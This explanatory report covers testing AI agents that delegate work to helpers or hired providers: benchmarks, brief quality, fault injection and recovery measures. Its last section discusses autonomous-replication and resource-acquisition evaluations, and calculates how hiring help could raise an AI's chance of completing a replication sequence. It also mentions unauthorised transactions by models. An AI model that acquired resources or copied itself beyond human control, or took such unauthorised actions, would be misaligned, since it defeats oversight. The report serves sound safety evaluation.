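SwarmBench, published in August 2026, has 400 tasks, 50 in each of eight types. Three types mainly test how the agent splits up work: downloading the right files from among near-duplicates, answering questions about two dozen or more documents, and solving difficult mathematics problems. Another three test how it chooses and uses helpers: reviewing a research paper from several perspectives, finding the cause of a software failure, and completing a treasure hunt. The last two test how it combines results: writing long survey articles and building tables that the helpers fill in from web searches. All main agents have to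 delegate to the same pool of six models.

The treasure hunt is also a good test of ordering. The main agent stays at a base on a hidden map and sends out scouts, which find keys and open chests, and carriers, which bring the opened chests back. A chest counts only when it reaches the base, and a carrier can't bring it back until a scout has found the matching key and opened it. GPT-5.4 did best, with 10.3% of the available value, and two of the ten main agents recovered nothing. The helpers may partly explain the low scores, since none of the six models scored above 2.2% when playing alone.

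Across all eight types, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5 as a main agent, second to GPT-5.4's 50.5, while the six helper models scored between 18 and 24 when each worked alone. That gap doesn't measure the value of orchestration, since neither of these stronger models has a solo score. A team also gets more attempts and can draw on several models. Some simpler methods show how much these advantages are worth:

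| Method | Questions about many documents | Tables from web searches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 18.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, best of several attempts | 20.7 | 17.7 |
| Voting among the six helper models | 34.9 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.4 directing the helpers | 48.8 | 38.7 |

Voting produces more than half of the improvement on both types of task without anyone splitting the work or writing a brief. It produces less than a quarter of the improvement on survey articles and none on software failures.

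The best evidence that orchestration itself helps comes from a comparison at equal spending. In SwarmBench, Gao and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 work alone, revising its answers until it had spent as much as it did when directing helpers. On survey articles, it scored 26.2 in an ordinary solo run, 31.3 with the larger budget, and 40.5 when directing helpers. The extra spending therefore accounts for about a third of the gain. Directing helpers also scored higher on two of the other three task types, but not on software failures. However, Haiku could use other models as helpers, and GPT-5-mini scores 33.4 on survey articles by itself, so some of the remaining gain may come from access to a model that writes better surveys.

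### Why more helpers didn't save more time

SwarmBench has two measures of parallel work:

parallelism rate = total time that helpers spent running / time during which at least one helper was running

parallelism gain = total time in model and tool calls / actual time from start to finish

The rate is the average number of helpers at work at once. The gain is meant to show how much longer the same calls would have taken one after another. Suppose the manufacturer's agent handles the report in three different ways, its helpers are always busy, and it works alone before they start and after they finish:

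| Plan | Helpers at once | Minutes with helpers running | Minutes working alone | Total minutes | Rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four helpers | 4 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 4.0 | 3.25 |
| Six helpers | 6 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 6.0 | 2.67 |
| Four helpers, each job done twice | 8 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 8.0 | 6.25 |

The second plan uses more helpers at once but takes longer, because the agent spends 20 minutes writing six briefs and reconciling six reports. That time lowers the gain but doesn't affect the rate.

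The published results show a similar mismatch between parallelism and gain. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate of the ten main agents, but it gained no more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer helpers at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain but only a moderate parallelism rate. The researchers attribute the difference to how well each agent organised the work, in particular whether it avoided needless waiting and repetition.

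Repeating work can also inflate the gain. In the third plan, duplicating every job nearly doubles it, but the manufacturer still waits 20 minutes and pays for twice as much helper time. A safer measure is the solo run's time divided by the delegated run's time, on tasks that both complete. The tester should report it next to the cost, since saving time can be expensive, as it was with the researchers' plans in MS-Eval.

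### Combining the results

A language model also scored each main agent in SwarmBench from 0 to 100 on splitting the task, creating and instructing helpers, and combining their results. The agents consistently scored lowest on combining results, with the largest drop on survey articles and web tables. Gao and colleagues conclude that current models are better at handing out work than at turning the results into one answer.

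This is plausible, but the scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The model's scores for combining correlated with a human annotator's at about 0.73, which suggests that they ranked the runs similarly. But the correlation would be the same if the model had scored combining 20 points too low in every run. Combining also comes last, so an agent that split the task badly may have had poor material to combine.

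Giving every agent the same finished reports would remove the second problem. Suppose three reports for the manufacturer contain 40 correct figures and 5 wrong ones, and the agent's summary includes 36 of the correct figures and 3 of the wrong ones. The agent kept 90% of the correct figures and removed 40% of the wrong ones. An agent that pastes the reports together would keep all the correct figures but remove none of the wrong ones. The tester should also check that the summary answers the manufacturer's question.

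### What a good brief contains

The most detailed advice on briefs comes from Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, who tell the main agent to write as if to a colleague who has just joined the project. Applied to the heat-pump job, the advice would look like this:

| What to include | Example |
|---|---|
| The task and the result needed | Translate the fourth filing and keep every table |
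| Why it matters | The report will compare sales across twelve companies |
| What the agent already knows | The official English names of the divisions |
| What is still uncertain | Whether the company counts heat pumps as air conditioners |
| What has already gone wrong | An earlier translation rendered *oku* as millions |

They also tell the agent to keep facts separate from guesses, and tell subagents to cite a source for every important conclusion. In the paper's worked example, the main agent tries to identify an Australian motorway, and three subagents agree on the answer. The agent notices that the consortium building the road doesn't quite match the question's description, and sends another subagent to check. The brief for that check sets out the open questions clearly but, contrary to the advice, doesn't explain why they matter or what the user originally asked.

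To test the instructions, the researchers ran DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. It scored 47.7% with no subagents, 50.0% with a bare tool for calling them, and 57.7% with the full instructions. If the runs are independent, the final 7.7-point gain has a margin of error of about 10 points, though comparing the runs question by question might narrow it. The instructions also encouraged the agent to delegate more and required citations, so better briefs may explain only part of any improvement.

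A cleaner test would change only the background in the brief, for example by replacing it with irrelevant text of the same length. *PACE* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, recommends this kind of placebo for messages between agents. In its experiment, real messages did no better than mismatched ones, but the mismatched messages used more tokens, which complicates the comparison.

#### Whether training helps

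Lan and colleagues also trained a small model on successful runs that followed their instructions. Before training, it never called a subagent, even when given the same instructions. Afterwards, more than 70% of the main agent's tool calls on BrowseComp were to subagents, and its score rose from 43.4% to 68.1%.

On the Chinese version of the benchmark, the untrained model scored 46.5%. The trained model scored 53.3% with delegation switched off and 73.3% with it on. About a quarter of the improvement therefore didn't depend on having subagents, probably because the model had become better at breaking down a question and keeping track of its progress.

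The other 20 points may not come from good coordination. Each subagent is a copy of the same model with fresh space for its working text, so delegation also helps the agent avoid running out of room. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size that manages its working text in other ways, scored 72.3%. Training taught the agent to delegate and made it better at research, but the results don't show that it would coordinate unfamiliar providers well.

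An agent can also learn from notes on earlier runs without any training. SwarmBench gave GPT-5.4 notes on useful workflows, practical tricks, and each helper model's strengths and weaknesses, and its score on survey articles rose from 48.2 to 54.7. Removing the notes about the helpers lowered scores the most, by an average of 2.5 points across four types of task. SwarmBench doesn't describe a separate set of tasks for writing the notes, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test. Notes can also lower scores, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 received notes from the document questions and its score on web tables fell from 19.1 to 11.4.

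### Whether more delegation means better work

The number of helpers an agent uses is a poor guide to the quality of its result, even though using many may look like skilled coordination. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 160 bookkeeping tasks with two harnesses, only one of which offered subagents. Each model's score is the average share of grading criteria it met.

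| Model | Runs with subagents | Subagents per task | Change in score with the second harness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 4.9 | −0.8 |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 | +0.5, +2.4, +7.5 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, Muse Spark 1.1 | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 | +0.5, −2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 | +1.3, +0.9 |

Claude Fable 5 delegated the most but did not improve. Only Grok 4.5's improvement is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Even that improvement may not come from delegation, because the second harness also blocks repeated tool calls and checks each call before running it. Running the second harness with its subagents switched off would separate the effect of delegation from the effects of these other features.

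The subagents' limited role may explain why they helped so little. They could read files but not change them, so they were useful for gathering information. But in a sample of poor runs by the three best models, most failures came from faulty reasoning about information the agent already had.

Comparisons between teams and single agents give similarly mixed results. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) gave three-agent teams and single agents the same limit on model calls for mathematics problems. The gpt-oss-120b team did better than the single agent, but the gemma-4-31B team did significantly worse. In *DrugCoding* (2026), a multi-agent version of a programming system for drug research averaged 97.4% across seven models, compared with 96.8% for the single-agent version. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.2 points with the multi-agent version, while the other six models lost an average of about 0.4 points.

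*PACE* pools hundreds of such comparisons. On average, teams scored about 3 percentage points lower than a single agent that made one attempt, and about 5 points lower than one that could make several. In comparisons that controlled the amount of thinking or the number of rounds, teams scored about 1 point lower on average. These averages include agents debating the same question, which is quite different from dividing up a job. The paper also cites evidence that teams did better on financial research that they could do in parallel, and worse on software and planning tasks where each step depends on the one before.

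*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) reports that a team of agents scored 0.185 on a simulated shopping task and a single agent in the same system scored 0.245, though the difference could be due to chance. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that for agents that serve users, the burden of proof is on the multi-agent design. That seems a reasonable default for jobs one agent can do. It is less relevant when the agent lacks a skill altogether, as the manufacturer's agent lacks Japanese accounting, because more attempts wouldn't supply the skill.

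### What independent providers add

Coordination is harder when providers are independent, partly because the agent must decide how much to tell each one. Full background improves the brief, but it may include details an outside provider shouldn't know, such as the date the manufacturer plans to enter the market.

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures a related skill, managing subagents. Twelve models each managed the same pool of subagents through 41 office scenarios. The manager could read only text, so it had to delegate work with images, audio and video, and it chose which files each subagent could open. The overall score multiplies the share of tasks completed by an average of four management measures, one of which is the share of granted files that the subagent opened. No model exceeded 50% on that measure. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 49.2%, which helped reduce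 its overall score to 60.0, although it completed 74.4% of the tasks.

This suggests that managers often grant more access than a job needs, but the measure is imperfect. A helper looking for one invoice may need access to a whole folder, and a helper that opens files unnecessarily improves the manager's score. For paid providers, the tester could mark in advance which facts each one needs and which are confidential, then measure the share of needed facts that the agent passed on and the share of unneeded confidential facts that it gave away.

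Providers may also be slow because they have other customers. If four providers each have an independent 90% chance of delivering on time, all four will do so only 66% of the time. A test with random delays would show whether the agent leaves spare time before the deadline and orders the translations first, since the sales chart depends on them.

Formats can conflict even when every provider's work is correct. A translator might give sales in millions of yen for the year to March, while a price collector reports monthly prices by calendar year. An agent that charts the two side by side will mislead readers. A2A's standard card lists the kinds of data a provider returns but has no field for units or accounting periods, so the agent has to specify these in each brief. A tester can plant such a mismatch and check whether the agent prevented it, corrected it when combining the results, or missed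 it.

Finally, independent providers have no common owner who can make them cooperate. A developer can inspect its own subagents' logs and change their instructions, but the translator and the price collector may have no agreement with each other. If their figures don't fit together, each can say it delivered what the agent ordered, and the agent may owe both in full. A test could therefore charge the agent for any rework that its briefs didn't prevent, so that poor coordination raises the cost of the finished report.

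## Testing recovery when a provider fails

When the translator in the heat-pump job stopped replying, the manufacturer's agent gave the remaining work to the runner-up and still delivered its report. To find out whether an agent does this reliably, a tester has to make providers fail on purpose. The studies cited here all used helpers that the testers supplied rather than independent paid providers, so they show how groups of agents cope with lost or faulty work, but not whether an agent gets its money back.

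### Errors passed on from subagents

In MS-Eval, Ding and colleagues found 124 cases across eight models in which an agent solved a task alone but failed the same task when allowed to delegate. They attribute over half of these failures to errors or unchecked results that spread from one subagent to the rest of the job.

In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol asked a subagent to collect data on teaching assistants' workloads. The subagent stopped after a few steps and returned a summary with details missing. The subagents that produced the spreadsheet and emails relied on that summary, and the task failed after 41 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the same task in 21 steps when working alone.

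Subagent errors explain 33 of the 45 tasks GPT-5.6 Sol lost and 14 of the 22 Claude Sonnet 5 lost. MiniMax-M3 lost 20 tasks, but it hadn't delegated in 14 of them. Subagents can also repair mistakes. Qwen-3.8-Max solved 20 tasks that it had failed alone, and the researchers credit seven of these to subagents that checked and fixed the work.

The researchers assigned these causes afterwards. Planting the failure is a more reliable way to measure its effect.

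### Planting one failure at a time

In fault injection, the tester runs a task normally, then repeats it with one planned failure and everything else unchanged. Over enough runs, the difference in results shows the failure's effect. To compare two agents, the tester should give both the same tasks, the same failures at the same points, and the same standard of success. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) compares recovery methods this way.

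*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that common agent benchmarks don't control the type of fault, how long it lasts, or whether there is another way to finish the task. All three affect what the agent should do. If the translator is offline for a minute, the agent should try again. If it is gone for good, retrying wastes time, and if no other translator is available, the agent should tell the manufacturer.

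*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes software that introduces permanent, temporary and intermittent faults into an agent's tools. The mix of faults is based on 57,240 public discussions of problems and fixes in 1,774 software projects. A test of hired agents would need similar records of how real providers fail, which will be hard to collect while the open market is so small.

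For the heat-pump job, a simulated translator could fail in six ways:

| Failure | What the translator does | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Accepts the fourth filing and never replies | Sets a deadline, asks for the status, then cancels and reassigns |
| Lateness | Delivers two hours after the deadline | Reassigns if waiting would cost more, and avoids paying twice |
| Partial result | Omits the last table but reports the filing as completed | Keeps the good part and orders the missing table |
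| Confident wrong result | Gets the units wrong and says it has verified every figure | Rejects the filing and looks for the same error in earlier ones |
| Price change | Raises its fee after three filings | Compares the cost of finishing with each translator |
| Disappearance after payment | Takes the whole fee in advance and stops replying | Withdraws access to files, claims a refund and finds a replacement |

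In every case, the agent should also tell the manufacturer if the failure changes the report's price, contents or delivery time.

A silent translator is hard to handle because it may have crashed or may be almost finished. An agent that reassigns the filing at once could pay for it twice. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends checking with the service that runs the work before submitting it again. It also recommends storing the task's requirements and progress outside any worker's conversation, so that a replacement can continue the work.

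In an example from *LogAct* (2026), researchers stopped a subagent after it had processed 1,184 of 2,000 folders because it was very slow. A second agent read the first agent's log, found the cause of the delay, and switched to a faster method. An outside provider probably wouldn't share such a log, so the delegating agent has to keep its own record of what it has accepted. A tester can check whether the agent pays again for the three filings it already has.

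### Measuring recovery

Four measures cover most of what a buyer needs to know:

detection rate = faulted runs in which the agent notices the failure / all faulted runs

time to detection = time when the agent first reacts − time when the failure first becomes visible to it

recovery rate = faulted runs that end with correct work / all faulted runs

extra cost = average cost of a faulted run − average cost of a normal run

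The tester should count a failure as noticed only if the log shows a reaction, such as a query to the provider or a rejected filing. The tester should also count false alarms in the normal runs, because an agent that replaces every translator after one minute will catch every one that goes silent but will also replace translators that are still working.

An average time to detection leaves out failures the agent never noticed, so an agent that notices only obvious ones can look fast. A measure such as the share of all failures noticed within ten minutes counts the missed ones too. Extra cost can mislead in a similar way. In the heat-pump job, the failure raised the cost of outside work by $9, from the planned $24 to $33. An agent that gave up after the fourth filing would have spent less than planned but delivered no report.

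Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 jobs correctly without faults. The tester repeats the 100 jobs with a planted failure in each:

| Stage | Runs | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Failure planted | 100 | |
| Agent notices it | 60 | 60% |
| Agent reassigns the work | 45 | 75% |
| Job ends correctly | 36 | 80% |

The agent retains 36/80, or 45%, of its normal performance. It loses the most jobs by not noticing the failure. The failure doesn't seem to affect the last stage, where the 80% success rate matches the agent's rate without faults. If the agent noticed every failure and the later rates stayed the same, 60 jobs would end correctly and it would retain 75% of its normal performance. If it instead reassigned every job in which it noticed a failure, only 48 would end correctly and it would retain 60%.

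One hundred runs give only a rough estimate. If the normal and faulted runs are independent, the 95% interval around 45% is about 34% to 59%.

### From lists of failures to planted faults

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. From a close study of 150 records, it sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking. The models are from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 era, so the failure frequencies have probably changed, but the list is still useful for deciding which failures to plant. *Aegis* (2025) turned all 14 types into planted errors, such as an agent withholding information or skipping a check, and produced 9,533 recorded runs.

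None of the 14 types covers a price rise or a worker that keeps the money, which is unsurprising because agents in the same system don't normally pay one another.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) planted mistakes in agents' replies in six systems to test how much a faulty agent harms its group. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other structures. Letting agents challenge each other's work and adding an inspector let the systems recover from up to 96.4% of the errors.

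*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, February 2026) planted 15 types of fault in three systems. Systems in which agents could go back and revise their work neutralised over 40% of the faults that caused systems with a fixed sequence to collapse. Stronger models coped better with faulty reasoning but were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions, because they followed instructions more strictly.

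### Lost and incomplete messages

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers gave 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work, to groups of agents built on three models. In the main experiment, they ran each task normally and with each of six faults. One fault was a lost request for work. In the other five, the finished evidence being handed off was missing, late, incomplete, wrong or out of date. The researchers repeated every combination three times, and 15,882 of the planned faults took effect.

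The experiment compared three ways of organising the agents. In the sequential groups, a worker's evidence passed through a verifier to a final agent, which made the decision. In the hierarchical groups, the worker reported to a supervisor. The flat groups had the same chain as the sequential ones, but the worker also sent its evidence directly to the final agent. When there was a fault, the flat groups completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential groups and 3.2% for the hierarchical ones.

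The hierarchical groups did poorly here, while a hierarchy did best in the 2024 experiment, but the two hierarchies were different. In 2024 the two lower agents could correct each other, while here the evidence had only one route to the supervisor. Having a second route seems to matter more than whether the structure is called a hierarchy. A second route helped only when it carried information that the fault had removed. When the final handoff went missing, the success rate of flat groups was 66.5 percentage points higher than that of sequential ones, but when the original request went missing, the difference was at most 0.5 points.

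That advantage is partly built into the experiment, because the planted fault didn't affect the second route. The workflows were also largely fixed, so the results are better evidence of how a developer should arrange agents than of how well an agent chooses a replacement. Using a different model recovered only 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, while changing to the flat structure recovered 19.3% to 27.0%. Recovery might depend more on the model if the delegating agent could hire another agent.

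#### Which failures go unnoticed

Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning. The share was 76.2% for incomplete evidence, where the main problem was noticing the gap, and 26.3% for altered content. It was zero when the final handoff was missing or late. In those cases the groups could tell that evidence had not arrived, but in the sequential and hierarchical structures they often had no other way to get it.

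Zhou and colleagues used a strict standard for success. They counted one run as a failure, even though its final answer was correct, because three required pieces of evidence were missing. This is reasonable for a report whose claims need sources, but it means the failure rates don't show how often the answers were wrong.

A correct result can also hide a missed fault. In a smaller experiment on protecting evidence, the flat groups completed every faulted task, even though an agent accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of runs. The recovery rate alone would have made these groups look excellent at handling bad work.

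The researchers also compared two kinds of protection on 106 failed runs. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates recovered 72 of them, and checking the evidence and fetching it again recovered the other 34. Neither method recovered any of the other's cases, so an agent that uses only one will fail to recover from a class of failures.

Fetching the evidence again worked only if the new copy was sound. In the sequential groups, it recovered all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, and none of 18 when the fault also affected the replacement. The manufacturer's agent had the same problem when it sent the fourth filing back to the translator that had misread *oku*.

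### When trying again helps

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined retries in a smaller experiment. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent worked through a chain of calculations in which each step used the previous result. The researchers, at the company Anote, planted five kinds of fault and ran each 30 times. They then repeated the experiment with the same calculations presented as a loan application.

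| Planted fault | Correct result, plain arithmetic | Correct result, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tool | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 30% | 40% |
| False information in the agent's working text | 0% | 0% |
| Contradictory results from subagents | 0% | 0% |
| Acting too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool broke, the agent did the calculation itself. That is a good response if the agent has the skill, but the manufacturer's agent couldn't replace its translator this way. A test of delegation should therefore include jobs that the agent can finish only by finding another provider.

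Retrying didn't help with the last three faults, because it reproduced the error and delayed its detection. But the fault was still present during the retry, so this shows only that repeating the same request is useless while the cause remains. It doesn't show whether rewriting the request or changing providers would help.

Chen and colleagues also planted an error in the first step of chains of different lengths. It spoiled an average of 0.9 later steps in a three-step chain and 4.7 in a seven-step chain. These averages exclude broken tools, which did no lasting damage. They acknowledge that the number grows partly because they designed each calculation to depend on the one before. The design also explains the zeros in the table, since a false value that stays in the chain always spoils the final answer. The experiment is useful for distinguishing types of failure, but its percentages shouldn't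 be applied to real jobs.

### Failures that involve money

Neither experiment includes a fee, so a tester has to build the last two failures in the heat-pump table from scratch. For a price change, the tester can set the increase close to the point where switching becomes worthwhile. Suppose the agent has accepted three filings and needs nine more. The runner-up charges $3 per filing and costs $2 to brief, so switching would cost $29. If the first translator raises its fee from $2 to $3.10 per filing, the agent should stay, since the nine filings would cost $27.90. If the fee rises to $3.50, the agent should switch, since they would cost $31.50. An agent that always accepts the increase or always switches will fail one of the two versions.

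To test a disappearance, suppose the translator takes $24 in advance, delivers three good filings and vanishes. The agent has paid $18 for nine filings that it doesn't have. It has $16 left of its $40 budget, enough for five filings from the runner-up if briefing costs $1. To recover well, the agent should claim a refund, order the five most important missing filings, and tell the manufacturer that the other four may be missing.

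The tester should record the share of the $18 that the agent recovers. This share also depends on the payment service, so some runs should allow a refund if the agent applies in time with evidence, and others should allow none. The tester should also record the amount at risk, because an agent that agreed to pay on acceptance would have no money to recover, which is a better result than recovering half of a needless advance.

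When recovery falls short, the agent can still limit the damage by telling the manufacturer what is missing. If it delivers eight filings and says that four are missing, the manufacturer can raise the budget or postpone a decision. If it presents the eight as a complete survey, the manufacturer may act without knowing about the gap. Both runs count as failures in the recovery rate, so evaluators should report separately how often the agent admits what is missing.

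## Using delegation scores in evaluations of resource acquisition and autonomous replication

The manufacturer's agent couldn't translate Japanese accounts well, but it had $40 to hire an agent that could. The ability to hire help also matters in safety testing. A resource-acquisition evaluation tests whether an AI system can obtain money, computing power, accounts or help. An autonomous-replication evaluation tests whether it has the abilities it would need to copy itself to new machines and keep running there. Failing one part of either evaluation is less reassuring if the system could pay someone else to do that part.

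The results so far come from agents that worked alone, used subagents, or made simplified purchases of computing power. They don't show how well an agent would do if it hired other companies' agents, so the link between delegation skill and replication is still supported mostly by argument and arithmetic.

### What the evaluations ask

ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, published an early set of these tests. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to do four things without human help:

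- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install itself on new systems and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and try another

A system doesn't have to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to meet this definition. The researchers wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had already leaked or stolen them. They worry mainly that copies outside human control could pay for more copies, which would make it much harder to say what the system could not do.

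*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes the economic half of this threat. Most agents stop when their operator stops paying for computing power and tools. An agent that earned money and spent it on both could continue without any particular user, and the paper argues that such agents are a near-term possibility. An agent with money could also hire other agents, and if it delegated well, it could get work done that it can't do itself.

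### The tests of 2023

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks, for 48 runs in total. A person judged each run as complete, partly complete or not complete.

| What the tasks involve | Tasks | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information or using a simple service | Find a password in a file system, list top news stories, look up an election result, make a phone call | 9 of 16 |
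| Money | Set up a Bitcoin wallet | 0 of 4 |
| Computing power | Install a language model on a rented server, retrain a model to handle longer texts | 0 of 8 |
| Help from others | Count the dogs in a picture, if necessary by giving the job to humans | 0 of 4 |
| Keeping an agent running | Write an agent program, make an agent restart automatically | 0 of 8 |
| Finding or deceiving people | Identify a company's new employees, obtain a consenting student's login details by email | 0 of 8 |

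None of the tasks required an agent to earn money, although that comes first in the definition. For most tasks, the researchers also supplied the accounts the agent needed. The tests therefore measured how well agents used resources more than how well they acquired them.

The researchers wanted to measure the agents' abilities rather than their inclinations, so human overseers overrode any refusals. In one run of the login task, refusals made up about 6% of the agent's actions. The overseers also reviewed actions that would affect the outside world and simulated the results of some of them.

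Three of the four agents could start subagents, including a web-browsing subagent. The results table numbers the agents without naming them, but its descriptions of the runs show which is which. GPT-4 completed two tasks without subagents and four with them. Both additional tasks required reading a web page, so the gain probably came from the browsing tool and not from dividing up the work well.

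The agents delegated badly. They often left account credentials out of their messages, apparently without realising that the subagent couldn't see them. In the login task, GPT-4's brief didn't mention the student's university, and the subagent researched someone else with the same name. The main agent then used this research in its email. A modern test would score the poor brief and the failure to check the result separately, but this evaluation recorded only that the task failed.

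Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from able to replicate. They had chosen tasks they considered easier than real replication, so an agent that failed most of them was unlikely to replicate. This reasoning is sound for an agent working alone, but weaker if the agent could have paid someone to install the server software, since it then wouldn't need to be able to install it itself.

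### RepliBench and the rise from 5% to 60%

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released the RepliBench benchmark in April 2025. Its 20 tasks cover abilities that a system would need to replicate itself, such as buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The Institute doesn't disclose the details of its high-risk tasks.

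The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives scores over time for 11 of the 20 tasks. These cover obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. The five best models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and keeping access.

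The Institute says that models are still unlikely to replicate in real conditions. Its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and a real system would also have to complete several such actions in order without anyone noticing. The scores measure ability on these tasks, and the Institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

A score of 60% on separate tasks is also weak evidence of how often a model would complete the whole sequence. If each of the four stages had an independent 60% chance of success, a model would complete all of them 13% of the time. If three stages had an 80% chance and one had no chance, the average would be the same, but the model would never finish. The published results, which are stronger in the early stages and weaker in the later ones, are closer to the second case. They also suggest that a model might be able to pay for help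 before it reached the stages where it needed help most, though someone would have to be willing to provide it.

#### Evidence from 2026

The Institute's figures stop at summer 2025. Models have improved considerably since then, so the figures probably understate what the best models can now do. More recent publications don't directly update these figures, because they test other things or rate older studies.

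Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies on whether they measured the right property, covered enough of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. Only two dealt with replication. They count RepliBench's original results as weak evidence against the ability to replicate, because the models fell short of what replication would require. The other study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), tested replication as a single job instead of splitting it into component tasks. Uuk and colleagues count it as weak evidence for the ability, but note that it doesn't demonstrate the full process.

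Because the two studies disagree, the review gives autonomous replication its lowest rating for quality of evidence, "Speculative", which doesn't measure how probable the danger is. The search for studies ended in August 2025, so the review doesn't cover the Institute's later figures. The reviewers' point about the gap between component tasks and the full process still seems right, since the rise to 60% was on component tasks.

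*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people who deliberately release self-replicating agents and agents that replicate on their own initiative, and warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release such agents. An agent that breaks into computers doesn't have to rent them. A low score for hiring and paying therefore can't rule out replication, because it only applies to routes that involve buying something.

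*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) instead tests whether an agent copies itself in response to problems that arise in an ordinary assignment. The agent has to keep a service running while an automated process periodically shuts down parts of it to free up resources. The test doesn't measure whether the agent could pay for new machines.

Developers' reports don't necessarily put replication first either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven main safety findings, and none is a score for replication or acquiring resources. The closest is that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions, when browsing or doing office work. That finding describes how the model tends to behave, not what it could do if someone directed it to acquire resources.

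### What hiring does to a chain of steps

Consider an invented evaluation with five steps. Working alone, a system succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is

0.9⁴ × 0.2 = 13%

The agent's average score of 76% makes it look far more capable than it is at completing the full sequence. But it also means that improving one step could make a large difference.

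Now let the system hire a provider for the weak step. A good provider completes this step 90% of the time. The system finds and hires a good one in 75% of its attempts, and in 80% of those cases it writes an adequate brief and uses the result correctly. If everything else fails, the step succeeds 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 54% of the time, and the chance of completing the sequence becomes

0.9⁴ × 0.54 = 35%

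The average score rises only from 76% to 83%, but the chance of completing the whole sequence almost triples. If the agent chose providers perfectly and lost nothing in the handover, that chance would be 59%.

Choosing when to delegate also matters in this calculation. If the system hired someone for all five steps and each step succeeded 54% of the time, it would complete the sequence only 5% of the time, less often than if it worked alone.

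These figures assume that the steps are independent, that the system can afford the provider, and that the provider is willing to do the work. Each assumption can fail:

| Situation | Success at the weak step | Success at all five |
|---|---|---|
| System works alone | 20% | 13% |
| Provider is affordable and willing | 54% | 35% |
| No affordable, willing provider half the time, so the system does the step itself | 37% | 24% |
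| Half of the requests lead to a report that ends the attempt | 27% | 18% |
| Best provider succeeds 60% of the time instead of 90% | 36% | 24% |
| System works alone but gets three independent attempts at the weak step | 49% | 32% |

In the last row, three solo attempts help almost as much as a provider, so the solo run needs the same budget as the run with providers. In a real setting, though, a failed attempt might alert someone, and the system might not get another.

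Independence is probably the least realistic assumption, because a system that misunderstands its situation in one step is likely to carry the mistake into the next. If the rates for the individual steps are right, the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20% solo and from 14% to 54% with the provider. The upper limits are the success rates of the weakest steps, since the whole sequence can't succeed more often than any one step. The lower limit with the provider is 14% because the five failure rates add up to 86%, which is the share of runs that would fail if no run had more than one failure.

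Whether a system can afford to hire help depends on which step it is weak at. A system that can't earn money can't pay a provider unless someone has given it funds or the provider accepts a share of future earnings. A system that can earn money but can't configure a server is better placed to pay someone else to do it. Delegation scores are therefore most relevant when the weak step comes after the system has money.

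### Which delegation skills the evaluations cover

RepliBench and the 2023 tests involve some of the six delegation skills, but they usually count only whether the whole task succeeded.

| Skill | How the replication tests cover it |
|---|---|
| Search | In the login task, the agent had to look for a web-hosting company. The score didn't measure how suitable the companies were. |
| Choice | The dog-counting task let the agent use software or ask humans. The score recorded only whether it got the right number. |
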